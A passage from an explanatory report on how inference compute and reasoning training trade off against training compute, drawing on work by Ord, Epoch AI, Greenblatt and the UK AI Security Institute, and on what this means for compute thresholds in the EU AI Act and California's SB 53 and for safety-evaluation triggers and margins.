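The two groups of models also differ in more than compute. If the token counts cover one pass through the 198 questions, one group used about 8,100 tokens per question, which is typical of a reasoning model, and the other used about 560, which is typical of an ordinary worked answer. The trade between training and inference compute would then partly reflect a different kind of training, which total FLOP doesn't capture.

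### Differences between tasks, and plateaus

The gpt-oss pair allows a cleaner comparison because OpenAI released both models on the same day and users can adjust how long each one reasons. The larger model scored higher at every budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. But the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer service agents.

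The larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder benchmarks. The results imply that inference replaces training least effectively on harder, longer tasks, although Ruiloba Portilla concludes the opposite at one point. If the larger model's lead grows as both think for longer, extra tokens are a poor substitute for the training that the smaller one lacks. This agrees with Snell and colleagues' results on hard questions. Each slope is based on only two settings, though, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

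Among models released in each half-year, the best scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens. That number has generally grown, so newer models can make use of longer answers, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens shows no consistent trend. Some of the flattening comes from comparing different models, because those that write the most are not always the best. A model that has stopped improving with longer answers may still gain from many separate attempts and a good checker, but the analysis covered only single runs.

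## Reasoning models

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its working. Developers train reasoning models to do this unprompted and at much greater length. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. Their lead over earlier models comes from extra training, which is a one-time cost to the developer, and from longer answers, which cost the operator more at every use. Researchers disagree about how much of the gain comes from each, and about how long the extra cost per answer will last.

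### How training lengthens the answer

Developers build long reasoning into a model mainly through reinforcement learning. A simple version works like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, such as a maths question or a programming task.
2. A program marks each attempt right or wrong.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in successful attempts become more probable and those in failed attempts less probable.
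4. The process repeats over a large set of problems.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at an equation and two succeed, both because the model substituted its solution back into the equation and caught a mistake. The next training update makes the model more likely to do that check, even though it takes another hundred tokens. This simple version of the training has no penalty for length, so answers tend to get longer as long as the extra work raises the success rate.

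Training has partly built an elicitation technique into the parameters of reasoning models. But the models still have to write long answers to get the full benefit, so each use still takes extra compute.

### Epoch AI's estimate

In August 2025, Epoch AI expressed the gain from reasoning as an equivalent increase in training compute. It fitted an S-curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models, which had no reasoning training, and compared o1 with its likely predecessor, GPT-4o.

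On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, o1 at its high effort setting had a gain of about 9. Gains were on the order of 10 on level 5 of the MATH benchmark, the hardest level, and on Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a mathematics competition. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the plain ones, a small one-time increase.

Epoch AI made a second estimate from two Anthropic models, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. Users of 3.7 Sonnet can switch its "extended thinking" on or off and set a token limit for it. The gains ranged from a factor of 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Roughly half of the gain, in orders of magnitude, was present with extended thinking off. If the total gain is a factor of 10, training and thinking time each contributed a factor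 of about 3.2.

The per-use cost is much larger than the one-time cost. With extended thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. A gain equivalent to 10 times the training compute therefore came with answers 20 to 60 times as long.

Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. For example, OpenAI's o3 may derive from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. The gain also depends on the length of the model's reasoning, so it varies even for one model on one test. The estimates are probably too low, because the fitted curve attributes gains to compute that came partly from better training methods.

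Reasoning helped on most of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had matching pairs of models. About 10% showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the rest rose by more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning helped less on benchmarks such as a creative writing test and GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks tend to use questions with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to train on, so the gain across ordinary work may be smaller.

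Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The index doesn't hold the length of answers constant, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from better training and how much from more inference.

### Splitting the gain at equal length

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses the same Claude data to make that separation in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). He plots scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens written. The points for 3.7 Sonnet, from no extended thinking to the longest setting, lie close to a rising straight line. The point for 3.5 Sonnet is on the left, slightly below that line.

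The vertical gap between the older model and the line is the gain from training, because both models have the same answer length there. The rise along the line to the longest setting is the gain from inference.

| Benchmark | Gain from training (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
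| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, 28 of the 34 points gained require answers up to 30 times as long. Without the extra tokens, an operator would gain only the other 6 points.

Ord had warned against comparing models at different budgets in an earlier essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). OpenAI's o3 scored up to 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, months after o1 had scored 32%. But o3's high setting used more than 1,000 times the inference compute of o1's low setting, and none of the published points for the two models had the same cost, so the chart could not show how much better o3 would be on an equal budget.

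### What the split depends on

Even with extended thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet never answers as briefly as 3.5 Sonnet. To compare them at equal length, Ord has to extrapolate 3.7 Sonnet's line to shorter answers, and the result depends on the shape he assumes for it.

On MATH level 5, the line rises 28 points over a thirtyfold increase in tokens, or about 19 points per tenfold increase. Extending the line to answers two to three times shorter lowers it by 6 to 9 points. If 3.7 Sonnet could shorten its answers that much without losing accuracy, those points would be attributed to training rather than to longer answers. Training would then account for 12 to 15 of the 34 points, and the share from longer answers would fall from 82% to between 56% and 66%. On GPQA Diamond, the same assumption would reduce the share from longer answers to less than half.

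This explains much of the disagreement with Epoch AI, whose even split attributes to training everything 3.7 Sonnet gains with extended thinking off, including any benefit from answers two to three times as long. Epoch AI also measures the gain it divides in training compute, whereas Ord uses percentage points.

A straight line also ignores the S-shape of benchmark scores, and Ord accepts that this makes the 92% on Mock AIME too high. An S-curve would stay higher at short lengths, which would widen the gap above 3.5 Sonnet and so increase the gain from training. Ord says the gain from training is still substantially smaller with any S-curve he fits.

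The choice of models threatens Ord's conclusion less. If Anthropic improved 3.7 Sonnet in ways other than reasoning training, some of the 6 points came from those improvements, and reasoning training contributed even less at equal length. The larger weakness is that all three splits come from one pair of models. Ord wanted the analysis extended to other companies and later generations of reasoning models.

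Dividing the gain between answer length and training is also a problem, because the effect of each depends on the other. In the invented scores below, a plain model gains little from a long answer.

| | Short answers | Answers 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40% | 45% |
| After reasoning training | 46% | 74% |

Adding training first and length second attributes 6 points of the gain to training and 28 to length. The reverse order attributes 5 points to length and 29 to training. Both breakdowns are correct. Ord uses the first, which is the useful one for working out what an operator must pay, since the 28 points disappear when the answers are short. But the developer could not have skipped the training and kept most of the gain, because length without training adds only 5 points.

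### More reinforcement learning

The first reasoning models needed so little extra training that almost any gain justified it. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) estimates that their total training compute was roughly 1.01 times that of the plain model, while their best scores required about 30 times as much inference compute. He then asks what happens when developers keep increasing the amount of reinforcement learning.

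His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME problems, using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for training is about half the slope for inference, so going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

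That can still add little to total training compute while reinforcement learning is a small part of it. The table shows the total as reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold at a time, with pretraining compute set to 1.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |

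Ord estimates that the tenfold increase between o1 and o3 was worth about as much as tripling the tokens in each answer. Spending 9% more on training is clearly better than tripling the cost of every answer, but the choice is less clear when training costs 5.5 times as much. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had already reached the third row by July 2025, with as much compute in reinforcement learning as in pretraining.

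Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, agrees that inference is often the more efficient way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve. It gives much less weight to the figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and the slopes are estimated from only a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one set of smaller experiments, an improved recipe gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of its costs.

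In a forum discussion, Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord made the broader forecast that the contribution of added compute to AI progress will fall by about half. He expected an appreciable slowdown in 2027 or later rather than in 2026, but did not rule out that a new way of using compute could prevent it.

### Longer answers or larger tasks

Reasoning models also work as agents, and a single task can cost many dollars. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked whether agents were getting more expensive relative to people. He used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. He divided the cost of reaching that horizon by its length to get an hourly rate.

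On a METR chart of time horizon against spending, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. That is about $10 and $240 per task, so a task 2.7 times as long cost roughly 25 times as much. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half, compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. Ord cautioned that the OpenAI prices may be several times too high because METR estimated them from o1's prices. He saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially.

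Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that inference costs can grow because a model uses more compute for the same work or because it does more work. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026) proposes measuring the cost as a share of what a person would charge for the task.

Suppose a model does a one-hour task for $3 when a person would charge $120, and a later model does an eight-hour task for $24 when a person would charge $960. The model's cost has risen eightfold but is still 2.5% of the person's, so the same increase could happen again without making the model uneconomic. If the later model instead cost $480, or 50% of what the person would charge, developers could not repeat that kind of progress. Greenblatt uses the term "inference scaling" only for this second case.

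He suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, though his charts illustrate the idea with invented data. He allowed for exceptions, such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where some of the key advances probably involved spending much more relative to human cost.

Ord replied the same day. He thought Greenblatt had noticed a real distinction but had not defined it quite right. One part of METR's data strengthened Greenblatt's case, because at low budgets the time horizon grew faster than spending. But the curves for successive OpenAI models crossed, so a newer model was not always cheaper for a task of a given length. Even where a newer model was better at every budget, its cheapest hourly rate could be higher.

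Greenblatt objected, and Ord conceded, that the curves show what happens when METR cuts off an agent that expected a larger budget, rather than the best a model can do for a given sum. An agent that leaves an essential step until late will look useless at half the cost, though it might have finished if it had known the limit.

Another problem with the hourly rate is that it divides a spending limit by a time horizon. The limit must be high enough to pay for successes on tasks longer than the horizon, so it exceeds the cost of a typical task. Costs calculated from METR's published run data at public token prices are much lower. GPT-5's successes on one- to two-hour tasks cost a median of about $1.29. Across successive frontier models, a success near the time horizon costs roughly 3% of the price of human labour, with no upward trend. These figures support Greenblatt's view, although they may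 understate costs if models tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks of a given length.

None of this overturns Ord's split of the Claude scores. Both models answered the same MATH level 5 questions, so larger tasks can't explain why one model's answers are 30 times as long. By Greenblatt's measure, though, the increase is small compared with the cost of human work. At $15 per million tokens, going from 500 tokens to 15,000 raises the cost of an answer from less than a cent to about 23 cents, while a person paid $120 an hour costs $20 for ten minutes' work. Another thirtyfold increase would raise the model's cost to $6.75, and one more would put it far above the person's.

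### Distilling the reasoning

Long reasoning can also become training data. In distillation, a strong model writes solutions, a program discards the wrong ones, and the developer trains a smaller model to imitate the rest. The strong model's inference is then part of the one-time compute used to produce the smaller model.

In a hypothetical example, a developer uses a model with 100 billion parameters to collect a million correct solutions of 10,000 tokens each. The model needs ten attempts per correct solution, so by the usual rules, generating all ten million attempts takes 2 × 10²² FLOP. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on the correct solutions adds 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If the smaller model then answers equally well at the same length, it saves 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer, and the savings match the compute used for generation and training after about 11 million answers.

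Distillation is one of the main reasons Epoch AI doubts that the burden of long answers will persist. A reader commenting on Ord's essay on reinforcement learning made the same objection, that gains that come mostly from inference today can become training gains later. Ord (2025) allows for this in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, where he says the consequences of inference scaling depend on whether developers use the extra inference to serve customers or to train further models.

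Developers can also train models to reason more briefly. Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, according to Epoch AI. Both methods have limits. Below some size, a model probably can't do general agentic work, however well its developer distils it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so their scores may overstate the saving.

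### The falling price of a fixed score

An earlier study by Epoch AI found that the price of matching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions, the price fell by a factor of 40 per year. These are prices per token, so an answer costs the same if a new model's tokens are a tenth of the price but it uses ten times as many.

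In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) avoided this by estimating the price of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token, using price data from April 2024 to November 2025. The table gives the results for models that had a better score or a lower price than any earlier model.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price for the same score | 90% interval |
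|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The last interval includes values below 1, so the price of a fixed score in software engineering may not have fallen. For the other two benchmarks, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the calculation with open models, which sell at thin margins because many companies can host them. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attribute a roughly threefold fall in price each year to better algorithms.

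Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can hold at once. If the price of matching the old record falls tenfold but a new record takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times what the old one did.

Higher spending accounts for part of the progress in scores. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running each benchmark fixed, the yearly improvement fell by about half on GPQA Diamond and by less than a fifth on Mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified. That is a much smaller role for inference on mathematics than Ord's 92%, but Ord compares two related models, while Gundlach and colleagues follow many models over time, including cheap ones that already benefit from distillation and better training.

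If the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a thirtyfold increase is offset in about one and a half to two years. But some of that fall comes from improvements such as cheaper chips, which cut the cost of short and long answers by the same proportion, so the long answer still costs 30 times as much. The ratio narrows only with shorter reasoning or a smaller model that needs less of it.

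Ord had also allowed for falling prices. In Forethought's essay on o3, he assumed that costs would fall fourfold a year, which would close a 1,000-fold gap in five years. If costs fell 5 to 10 times a year, closing it would take three to four years. In his later essay on agents, he also expects practical use to lag behind the best results until costs come down. The remaining disagreement is largely about how long that lag is and whether it is growing.

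The training compute needed for a fixed level of ability has fallen even faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that it fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year between 2023 and 2025, depending on how one averages across ability levels. An older estimate, for pretraining alone, was a factor of 3 per year. The newer estimate includes post-training but counts only training compute, so a model that reaches a score by writing longer answers appears more efficient. Some of the compute apparently saved in training may be used at inference instead.

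### Scores, tokens and prices in newer models

Epoch AI compares two reasoning models at different effort settings on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. Both scored about 27%.

| Model and effort setting | Date | Output tokens for the whole test | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, high | April 2025 | 43 million | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, low | December 2025 | 5 million | 1 |

The newer model needed about 8.6 times fewer tokens, but each token cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. That is equivalent to about fivefold over a year, at the lower end of the usual range. Comparing token counts alone would have overstated the saving by a factor of almost three.

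The UK's AI Security Institute has since tested newer models over a much wider range of budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. All the models ran at high reasoning effort and could submit many answers. When a model's context filled up, it replaced earlier material with a summary and continued. In half the runs, the models received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

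The table gives the average gain when the budget rises from the largest commonly used size to the study's limit. The last column gives that gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
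| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the largest budget tested, and the gain per tenfold increase is close to that on FrontierMath. McFadyen and colleagues describe TerminalBench as having little room for improvement beyond its usual budget, but they raised that budget by only 37%. On HealthBench, by contrast, 625 times more tokens made almost no difference.

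The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is fewer than two problems. An attempt counted as successful if any of its submissions was right, which makes these scores closer to coverage than to ordinary accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 points without that feedback.

The study gave every model the same budgets, so it offers part of the comparison between generations that Ord had asked for. Newer models generally reached higher scores and began to solve problems with fewer tokens. In a task-level analysis of six benchmarks, including a set of cybersecurity tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved a larger share of tasks on every benchmark. On tasks a model could solve, newer models used significantly fewer output tokens on four of the six benchmarks, but not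 on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

Better training has thus continued to raise scores at equal token budgets. This contradicts a simple reading of Ord's split, in which nearly all progress comes from longer answers. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because each new model also differs in its pretraining and data. The study also doesn't report prices, and equal token budgets can differ in cost, as GPT-5.2's higher price per token on FrontierMath shows.

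## Compute thresholds and safety evaluations

Some laws use training compute to decide which AI models need extra safety checks. The measure is convenient because a developer can estimate it before a model is finished, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Post-training enhancements weaken the connection between compute and capability, since they can improve a model's performance with little or no additional training compute.

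### What the EU counts

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models posing "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a model falls in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that puts such a model on the EU market must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The company can also argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

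*Recital 111*, an explanatory passage in the Act, includes in the total any compute meant to improve the model "prior to deployment". Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give more detail:

| Use of compute | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|
| Training that changes the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly available | No |
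| Training a larger model whose answers the new model learns from | No |
| Training a separate reward model | No |
| Safety evaluations | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |

The guidelines don't mention inference for customers, but the words "prior to deployment" suggest that it doesn't count toward the threshold. If a developer generates forty answers to a question and trains on the best one, the compute for all forty counts, but apparently none of it would if an operator generated forty answers and submitted the most common one.

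The hypothetical distillation example in the previous section used 2 × 10²² FLOP to generate solutions and 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train the smaller model on them. Under the guidelines, both amounts would count if the solutions stayed private, and inference would make up 97% of their sum.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The most compute-intensive fine-tuning in Davidson and colleagues' survey used about 10%, so none of the surveyed enhancements would trigger those duties. But the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

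The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. The criteria include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, so the Commission could consider the gains from an agent program.

Most of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on local firms. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, by April 2026 tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months, but the Commission had not committed to a change. A higher threshold would exempt more models, both those that owe their abilities mainly to training and those that use more inference compute to make up for less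 training.

### California's threshold

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. That list doesn't include the compute used to answer users' questions.

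Most of the law's requirements apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A small company could therefore build a very capable system on a model below the compute threshold and fall outside most of the law because of both its revenue and the model's compute.

Lawmakers had considered a more flexible bill. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation. California therefore cannot designate a model based on its capabilities, as the EU can.

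### Ord's argument against thresholds

In a February 2025 essay for Forethought, Ord argued that inference scaling could break this whole approach. He gave the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ because it uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute. The essay offers this rule of thumb:

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × orders of extra inference compute

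For Ord's example, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, which he rounds to 27. The result depends heavily on the 0.7, which lies within the range of 0.5 to 1 given earlier. The table shows how much extra inference compute a 10²⁴ model would need to match larger ones.

| Value of one order of inference, in orders of training | To match 10²⁵ FLOP | To match 10²⁶ FLOP | To match 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
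| 0.5 | 100 times | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 0.7 | 27 times | 720 times | 19,000 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

The rule has no upper limit, but real techniques can replace only so much training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that 2 to 3 extra orders of magnitude of inference compute can replace about 2 orders of magnitude of training compute, after which performance usually levels off. In mathematics and coding, 5 to 6 extra orders can replace 3 to 4. By these estimates, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model on many tasks, but could match a 10²⁷ FLOP model only in mathematics and coding. Partly because of these limits, Ruiloba Portilla concluded that training compute thresholds remain useful.

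Ord had softened his position by October 2025, when he published a report on the same subject with the research organisation GovAI. The February essay has a section on "breaking" governance by compute thresholds, while the October report has one on how inference scaling complicates it. Ord now says that thresholds need not be abandoned, because extra inference also helps models with a lot of training compute, and the most capable systems will probably still have both.

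Ord suggests a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to make good use of long reasoning. This would cover more of the relevant models, but regulators would have to decide which kinds of training qualify. They could also rely more on tests of what a model can do with a large inference budget. Ord thinks the EU could do this under its existing law but California could not.

### Inference during training

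Ord points out that if each answer takes 100 times as much compute, a developer can run only 1% as many tasks on the same chips, so a powerful new model has less immediate effect on the world.

Inference during training could have the opposite effect. A developer can distil a model's long reasoning into a new model that answers quickly, then repeat the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in this way. After 40 days of training, its network alone played at a professional level, with an Elo rating of 3,055. Searching through possible moves raised its rating to 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Ord notes that no developer was known to have made the full cycle work for language models, and that it might level off quickly.

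Compute used this way does count towards the EU threshold. Ord is concerned that a developer could make rapid progress internally without outsiders knowing, because the Act requires oversight only when a company puts the model on the EU market. The Commission's FAQ partly addresses this concern. A provider must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold, and some internal uses count as placing a model on the market, such as those essential to a service for customers. A model used only for internal research could still go unnoticed.

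### A proposal to count inference

Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting some inference compute toward legal training compute thresholds. Regulators would work out how much inference compute a model would normally use given its training compute, convert any excess into equivalent training compute, and check whether the combined total crosses the threshold.

In their example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would normally use about 10¹¹ FLOP of inference, but its developer uses 10¹⁵. They treat the excess as three orders of magnitude, worth about two orders of training, so the model counts as 10²⁶ FLOP and falls under the EU rules. (The excess is actually four orders. The model would cross the EU threshold either way.)

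A more serious problem is that Pistillo and Villalobos define inference compute as the amount used for a whole request, but their normal level of 10¹¹ FLOP is about right for a single token. With the usual 20 training tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has about 91 billion parameters and uses 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. An ordinary 500-token answer takes 9 × 10¹³ FLOP, about 900 times their normal level. Taken literally, the rule would count almost any use of the model as excessive, so a workable version would also need a standard answer length.

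Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that developers may have little reason to avoid a threshold by replacing training with inference, because the extra inference makes every answer more expensive. They also say that enforcement could be difficult in mathematics and coding, where inference can replace so much training that regulators might have to watch hundreds of smaller models.

Ord raises the more basic objection that a training threshold regulates the model itself, whereas a threshold that includes inference also depends on how someone uses the model. The developer of a downloadable model can't know how many answers each user will generate, and the same model could be above the threshold for one user and below it for another.

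### One demonstration or wide use

The objection about cost applies much less to someone who needs only a few answers than to a company with many customers. Davidson and colleagues make this distinction in their survey, and Ord applies it to stolen models. A thief who wants to run a model as a large business still has to pay for inference, so the theft saves relatively little. But one who needs only a few high-stakes answers, perhaps for help with a weapon, can afford to spend heavily on each.

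Suppose someone uses the 91-billion-parameter model above with 10,000 times the compute of a 500-token answer, as in Ord's example. Each task then takes 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The Commission's guidelines put the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and assume that a training run uses half of it. At that rate, the compute needed is:

| Use | Chips and time |
|---|---|
| One task | 31 minutes on one chip |
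| 100 tasks | 51 hours on one chip |
| A million tasks a day | about 21,000 chips running constantly |

These figures are optimistic, because inference often uses chips less efficiently than training, and the model would have to be split across several chips to fit in memory. Even if the true figures were ten times higher, a small group could run a hundred tasks, but running a million a day would take a very large data centre.

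For a few tasks, the cost of inference offers little protection. The plateaus described above offer more, and so does the difficulty of recognising a right answer, because a person who can't tell which of 10,000 attempts worked gains much less from them.

### Triggers for new tests

AI companies also set their own rules for when to test a model for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as the amount of compute. It also required tests every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The October 2024 version kept the factor of four but changed the second trigger to six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods.

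A time-based trigger is easy to apply because nobody has to estimate how much new techniques improve performance. The SaferAI estimate described earlier allows a rough comparison of the two triggers. At its central rate of a tenfold gain per year, new techniques produce a gain of about 3.2 times in six months, close to the fourfold trigger. At the other rates that Lifland and colleagues considered defensible, the six-month gain is between 2 and 6.3 times.

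Because the two triggers are separate, a model that falls just short of both could have gained almost 4 × 3.2, or about 13 times, in effective compute since its last test, if the two kinds of improvement don't overlap. Most techniques in the 2023 survey exceeded a factor of four on tasks that suited them, so a single new technique could also do so before six months have passed.

### Sizing a safety margin

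Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models with the best available enhancements and treating the result as a lower bound, because better techniques may appear later. They also propose a safety buffer, meaning that developers introduce protective measures before a model reaches the level considered dangerous.

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it scores 60% on a certain test, and its models gain 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Later enhancements might raise the score as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would, which is 10.5 to 19.5 points (15 × log₁₀(5) to 15 × log₁₀(20)). The developer needs a safety margin below 60% to cover this gain and, if it tests only after each fourfold increase in effective compute, the growth between tests.

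| Gain from later enhancements | Score at which protection starts | Score if the model may also grow fourfold before the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 49.5% | 40.5% |
| 20 times | 40.5% | 31.5% |

The fourfold increase in compute between tests accounts for 9 points of the margin, almost as much as an enhancement equivalent to 5 times the training compute. Testing more often would therefore allow a smaller margin.

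If lawmakers believe that plain models become dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP and apply a margin of 5 to 20 times, they would set the legal threshold between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Applying a gain measured on one test to another can produce a badly wrong margin. In the survey, fine-tuning the smallest Minerva model improved its MATH score as much as 1,700 times more training compute would. On GSM8K, that much compute would imply an improvement of 94 points, but the same fine-tuning added only 12.1. It is safer to measure how many points several enhancements add to the score on the dangerous-capability test itself, and to use training compute only as a rough check.

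A developer can also build the margin into the pass mark. In 2023, according to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and considered a model to have reached a threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. However, someone who can recognise a success can keep trying until the model succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 90% chance in 22. Much of the apparent margin therefore covers repeated sampling, which is already available, leaving less for techniques not yet invented.

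Davidson and colleagues think a smaller buffer may be enough if a developer monitors how customers use the model and can block dangerous enhancements. A developer that publishes its model's parameters loses that control, so its buffer has to cover everything others might add later.

### The token budget behind a score

A test result also depends on how many tokens the evaluator lets the model use. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, o3 scored 76% and 88% at the two budgets OpenAI reported in December 2024. A safety rule that applied at 80% would have covered the same model at the higher budget but not at the lower one.

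In the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests (see the previous section), this effect varied widely by subject. A tenfold larger budget added about 12 points on FrontierMath, while a far larger increase barely changed HealthBench scores.

Suppose a model scores 42% on a dangerous-capability test with 1 million tokens, and the developer's limit is 50%. With 10 million tokens, the model would score about 54% and exceed the limit if the test behaves like FrontierMath, but its score would hardly change if the test behaves like HealthBench. To tell which case applies, an evaluator must test at several token budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, a low score is weak evidence that the model is safe.

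According to Ord, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires developers to take inference compute into account. The right inference budget for an evaluation depends on whom the evaluator is worried about. At the chip speed used above, the 91-billion-parameter model generates 10 million tokens in about an hour on one chip, ignoring the extra work of handling long contexts. A group with 1,000 chip-hours could generate about 10 billion tokens, a thousand times the largest budget in the Institute's FrontierMath test.
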